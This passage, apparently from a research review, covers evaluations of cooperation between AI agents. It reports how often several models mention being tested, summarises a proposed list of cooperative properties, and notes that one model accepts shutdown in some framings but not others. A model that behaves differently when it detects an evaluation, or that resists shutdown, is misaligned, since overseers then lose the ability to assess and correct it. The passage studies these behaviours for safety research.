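To check whether the models recognised that they were being tested, Perrault and Wilder examined 400 responses from each and counted how often the reasoning or stated rationale referred to an evaluation, a simulation or something artificial.

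| Model | Baseline | Public choices | Told it is an evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

GPT Sol mentioned being in an evaluation in only 4 of its 400 responses. About a third of the 400 came from prompts that said it was in one, so it mentioned the evaluation at most 3% of the time when it had just been told. Not mentioning an evaluation is clearly not evidence that a model is unaware of it, and Perrault and Wilder treat all these rates as minimums. The rates also don't show whether awareness changed any choices.

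Tilli proposes that researchers measure the properties that make up cooperative behaviour and work out how each affects the outcome when agents meet. The list has five groups:

- basic motives, such as altruism, spite and patience
- the ability to model oneself and others
- communication and commitment, including honesty and coercion
- the ability and tendency to follow social norms
- strategic ability, such as consistency and resistance to exploitation

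Researchers could test a single property with many different tasks, so that the wording of any one task would matter less. Some of these tasks might also be harder to recognise as tests. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* does something similar by automating parts of an agent's job to separate ability from willingness.

Properties measured separately are hard to combine into a prediction of how an agent will behave. Huynh and colleagues tested whether models could tell which strategy had the higher payoff. Several passed, but this did not predict their play, because they kept contributing regardless. Altruism is also hard to measure in isolation, because GPT Sol will accept shutdown for a "continuation" but not for a "fork". Tilli's *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) allows for this by adding interactive properties, which appear only in relation to other agents.

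Tilli still thinks simulated dilemmas are useful for checking whether agents with known properties behave together as predicted. Perrault and Wilder's experiments are similar, since each strategy tests a prediction about one possible reason for cooperating. They too expect their results to transfer poorly, because current models readily change their behaviour with the framing of the task and the role it suggests. They offer the method mainly for future models, which they expect developers to train towards more stable dispositions.
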